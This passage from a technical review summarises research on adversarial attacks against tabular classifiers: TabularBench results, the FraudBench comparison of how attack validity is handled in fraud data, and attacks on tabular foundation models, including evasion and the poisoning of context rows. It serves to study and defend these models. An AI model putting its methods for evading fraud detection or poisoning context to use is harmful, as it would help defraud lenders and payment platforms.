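These scores cover only the attacker's class, so a model can raise its score by predicting that class more often. After adversarial training, TabNet had the best phishing score, 91.8%, but it also flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses. On the intensive-care data, it predicted death for almost every patient, with an overall accuracy of 10.4%. Another version of TabNet, trained adversarially with GOGGLE data, scored 100% on loans by rejecting every applicant.

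Adversarial training can make a model more robust with little loss of AUC on unaltered records. It raised RLN's accuracy under attack on loans from zero to 63.0%, while its AUC on unaltered records fell from 0.719 to 0.716. TabTransformer's AUC on phishing fell from 0.981 to 0.974.

Adding synthetic data sometimes made adversarial training work where it had failed. On loans, VIME's robust accuracy was 10.4% after adversarial training alone and 66.1% with TVAE data added, while its overall accuracy fell by only about two points. With TVAE data but no adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 0.7%. TVAE data hardly changed RLN's robust accuracy, and GOGGLE data cut it from 63.0% to 32.0%.

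No source of synthetic data was best in every case. Cutmix gave the most robust adversarially trained model in 7 of 20 combinations of architecture and dataset, more often than the generative networks, while CTGAN did best on unaltered records. Simonetto and colleagues also found that after adversarial training, models that did well on unaltered loans tended to do well under attack. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.15 before the training. Part of this correlation may come from the scoring, since a model that rejects more applicants does better on both measures.

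Attacks that ignored the rules gave very different results. With ordinary training, RLN classified 90.1% of phishing addresses correctly under one such attack and 10.8% under CAA. The attack that ignored the rules had mostly produced invalid records, which count as failed attacks.

Without any defence, all the malware models kept at least 92% accuracy under attack. The models may be robust, or the CAA attack may search poorly among 24,222 columns, although its search stage, MoEvA2, did succeed against random forests on malware data.

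*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* later attacked the same networks on three of the datasets and added tree models. Without a defence, STG was the most robust on all three, with 52.6% on loans, 56.9% on phishing and 63.6% on intensive care. The intensive care figure was only 50.3% in the earlier benchmark, so adversarial training may have harmed STG more than the table suggests. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, kept only 10.3%, 16.3% and 35.7%.

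*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used CaFA to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training records. The kernel machines were more robust on the phishing and bank data but less robust on the Adult income data. The robustness scores count only the attacked records that satisfied the rules, so the models may have been scored on different records.

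### Scoring models when fraud is rare

If 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.83% accurate. AUC can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 payments include ten frauds, and a model ranks 40 honest payments as more suspicious than any of the frauds. Each fraud still ranks above the other 950 honest payments, so the AUC is 0.96, but an investigator working down the list has to check 50 payments to find all ten frauds.

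PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects this cost. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each fraud's place in the list:

$$\text{PR-AUC} \approx \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{i}{40+i} \approx 0.12.$$

In a large dataset, a random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of records that are fraudulent. A PR-AUC of 0.12 is therefore much better than random if 1% of payments are fraudulent, but worse than random if 20% are.

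### FraudBench

*FraudBench* (August 2026) tests how much the treatment of validity affects a robustness result. It compares four versions of the same attack:

1. **Rules ignored.** CAPGD runs without its repair step, and every altered record counts.
2. **Filtered afterwards.** The same attack runs, and a checker then discards invalid records.
3. **Repair at each step.** The attack corrects the record after every move. On loans, it recalculates the instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. On the other datasets, it restores a single 1 in each one-hot category.
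4. **Repair and mutability limits.** The attack also leaves alone any column the attacker could not change, such as credit-bureau records.

The target is a neural network with two hidden layers. The attack takes ten steps and may change each processed column by at most 0.1, which for a numeric column is a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows results for loans from Lending Club, online payments from IEEE-CIS and simulated card payments from Sparkov. "Valid flips" are valid records that changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs.

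| Attack | Lending Club, PR-AUC | Lending Club, valid flips | IEEE-CIS, PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS, valid flips | Sparkov, PR-AUC | Sparkov, valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| Rules ignored | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 | 0 |
| Repair at each step | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
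| Repair and mutability limits | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

An evaluator who removed invalid Lending Club attacks only after generating them would conclude that the model was almost unaffected. An attack that followed the rules from the start could produce more than 700 times as many valid prediction flips within the same distance limit.

On Lending Club, 20% of the loans are in the positive class, so a random ranking scores about 0.20. The model scored 0.105 under attack, which means it ranked bad loans as safer than good ones more often than chance would. Its score before the attack, 0.308, was not strong either.

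### Why loans and payments gave opposite results

Limiting which columns an attacker can change raised the number of valid flips on Lending Club and nearly eliminated them on IEEE-CIS. *FraudBench* attributes the difference to whether the model relies on the columns the attacker can still change. On Lending Club, borrowers choose the loan amount, purpose and term and report their own income, all of which strongly affect the prediction. On IEEE-CIS, much of the useful information is in columns the payment platform controls.

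This explains why the limits did not weaken the loan attack, but not why they raised the count of valid flips. The published rates imply about 2,830 flips with or without the limits, but only 73% were valid without the limits, compared with 100% with them. The repair step corrects the instalment but does not enforce other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. Freezing those columns probably stopped the attack from breaking such rules. On IEEE-CIS, the limits reduced the total from about 200 flips to 4.3, so the attack itself failed there.

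The IEEE-CIS result may make the model look safer than it is. With a limit of 0.1 per column, the attack can lower the 1 that marks a category only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1. The repair step then restores the original category, so the attack can never switch from one card type to another. It also cannot make the cheap changes of device type or email domain that often worked for Kireev and colleagues on what appears to be the same payment data.

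### Changes in ranking and the effect of defences

XGBoost has no useful gradient, so *FraudBench* compared model types with the Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores. On IEEE-CIS, when the attack was not constrained by the rules, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC, 0.109. An ensemble that averages the predictions of a neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression scored 0.063, and XGBoost alone scored 0.037. After filtering, the order reversed, and XGBoost led with 0.548. On Lending Club, filtering changed the best model from XGBoost to the ensemble.

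Neither ranking shows which model would best resist an attacker who follows the rules, because the Square Attack did not have those rules built in. The Square Attack may also be too weak for tree models. On a fourth dataset, of anonymised card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under the Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, though the two attacks may have had different distance limits.

The next table shows PR-AUC with defences in place. The attack used repair and mutability limits, except on the anonymised card payments, whose columns have no known rules.

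| Defence | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov | Anonymised cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.501 | 0.598 |
| Adversarial training | 0.316 | 0.453 | 0.577 | 0.580 |
| Clipping outliers | 0.105 | 0.367 | 0.326 | 0.572 |
| Ensemble | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with rules. On Lending Club, the adversarially trained model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did when it was not attacked. The attacks used in training and testing had the same distance limit, so a larger or different attack might do more damage.

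Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. An attack that moves a number by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely push it past the limit. Clipping also changes genuine extreme values, which may be why it lowered the score on Sparkov and IEEE-CIS.

*FraudBench* used three runs, which is too few for the anonymised card data. It sampled a tenth of that data and kept a fifth of the sample for testing, which left about ten frauds in each test set. The score without a defence had a standard deviation of 0.262 across runs, so the differences between defences mean little. The benchmark also set no monetary budget for attacks and did not run the stronger CAA or MoEvA2 attacks.

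### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns from millions of synthetic tables before it receives any real data. With each new record, it also receives a set of labelled rows, called the context, such as past loans and their outcomes. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known models of this kind.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that version 2 of TabPFN behaves much like a weighted vote among context rows. Making the weights equal reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49. If three past payments have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first was fraudulent, the vote gives a new payment a 70% chance of fraud. An attacker could lower this estimate by altering the new payment to shift weight to the honest payments, or by changing the first payment's label. TabICL instead behaves as if it averages each class and picks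 the class whose average is closest.

Changing only the new record is enough to fool both models. The table shows percentage accuracy under CAA, from *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. As in TabularBench, the accuracy figures cover only the attacker's class.

| Model and defence | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabPFN, retrained weights | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
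| TabPFN, replaced context | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| TabICL, retrained weights | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| TabICL, replaced context | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |
| RLN, adversarial training | 63.0 | 52.3 | 66.6 |

Testing with a gradient attack alone would have missed much of this weakness. On the phishing data, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD but only 20.2% when the evolutionary search followed. Longer searches reduced accuracy further on the phishing and intensive-care data.

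Keeping the model secret did not always protect it. Attacks computed on VIME cut TabPFN's accuracy on loans to 9.9%, almost as low as attacks computed on TabPFN itself, but left its accuracy on phishing at 90.0%. Hiding context rows protected TabPFN on loans, where an attacker with a tenth of the rows cut accuracy to 46.0%, compared with 9.2% for an attacker with all of them. On intensive care, the difference was only six percentage points.

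Foundation models can also serve as surrogates for attacking other models, and they need no training for each new task. On the intensive-care data, attacks computed on TabICL cut XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4% to 56.7%. But on the loan data, ordinary networks were better surrogates. Attacks computed on VIME reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2%, compared with 32.7% for attacks computed on TabPFN.

### Replacing the context

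Adversarial training normally changes a model's weights. A foundation model also allows a defender to change the context, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* introduces a way to do this:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the records in one part, using the other four as context.
3. Put the altered records back in place of the originals, with their correct labels.
4. Repeat for each part, for up to 20 rounds. Always start from the original records, so that the changes stay within the limit.

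The new context contains disguised frauds labelled as frauds, so a new record with a similar disguise should match them. Using this context worked much better than retraining the weights and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered records. On phishing, TabICL's overall accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 95.7%. Its 75.6% under attack is therefore arguably more useful than the 90.0% of adversarially trained STG, which flagged about 22% of legitimate addresses. On loans and intensive care, the best adversarially trained networks still did better.

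The attack used to build the context had to be strong. When defenders built it with CAPGD alone, TabPFN kept 94.7% accuracy on phishing under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, about the same as with no defence. Testing only with CAPGD, the weaker attack, would have made the defence look almost completely successful.

*RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026) uses "adversarial training" in a different sense. Its adversary searches for kinds of synthetic table on which the foundation model performs worst relative to methods such as XGBoost, and the model then trains on more of them. This raised a normalised AUC by up to 10.8 percentage points over the strongest baseline. The result measures accuracy on ordinary tables, not resistance to altered records.

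### Corrupting the context

Attackers can also replace context rows. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on network traffic, with 2,000 context rows. The attacker set a few columns to an extreme value in ten rows and labelled those rows harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then misclassified 95.9% of malicious traffic with those values as harmless, and TabICL misclassified 99.7%. Accuracy on other traffic stayed near 100% even with many more poisoned rows, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

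The extreme value was ten standard deviations from the average, so a range check could catch it. The attack never succeeded against XGBoost, but that model was trained on clean data, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform if trained on poisoned rows.

An attacker who could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled rows had no clear effect on accuracy, even when rows close to the opposite class filled up to 20% of the context. The experiment covered only this one way of choosing rows, on two datasets where every model was almost always right.

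The same study altered test records and compared the attack with random noise of the same size. On one dataset, at the largest distance limit, the attack fooled TabICL only 0.6 percentage points more often than noise did. Its success rate there was high because almost any disturbance could fool the model. On the other dataset, the attack succeeded 51 percentage points more often than noise at the same limit. Neither test required the altered records to follow the rules of network traffic.
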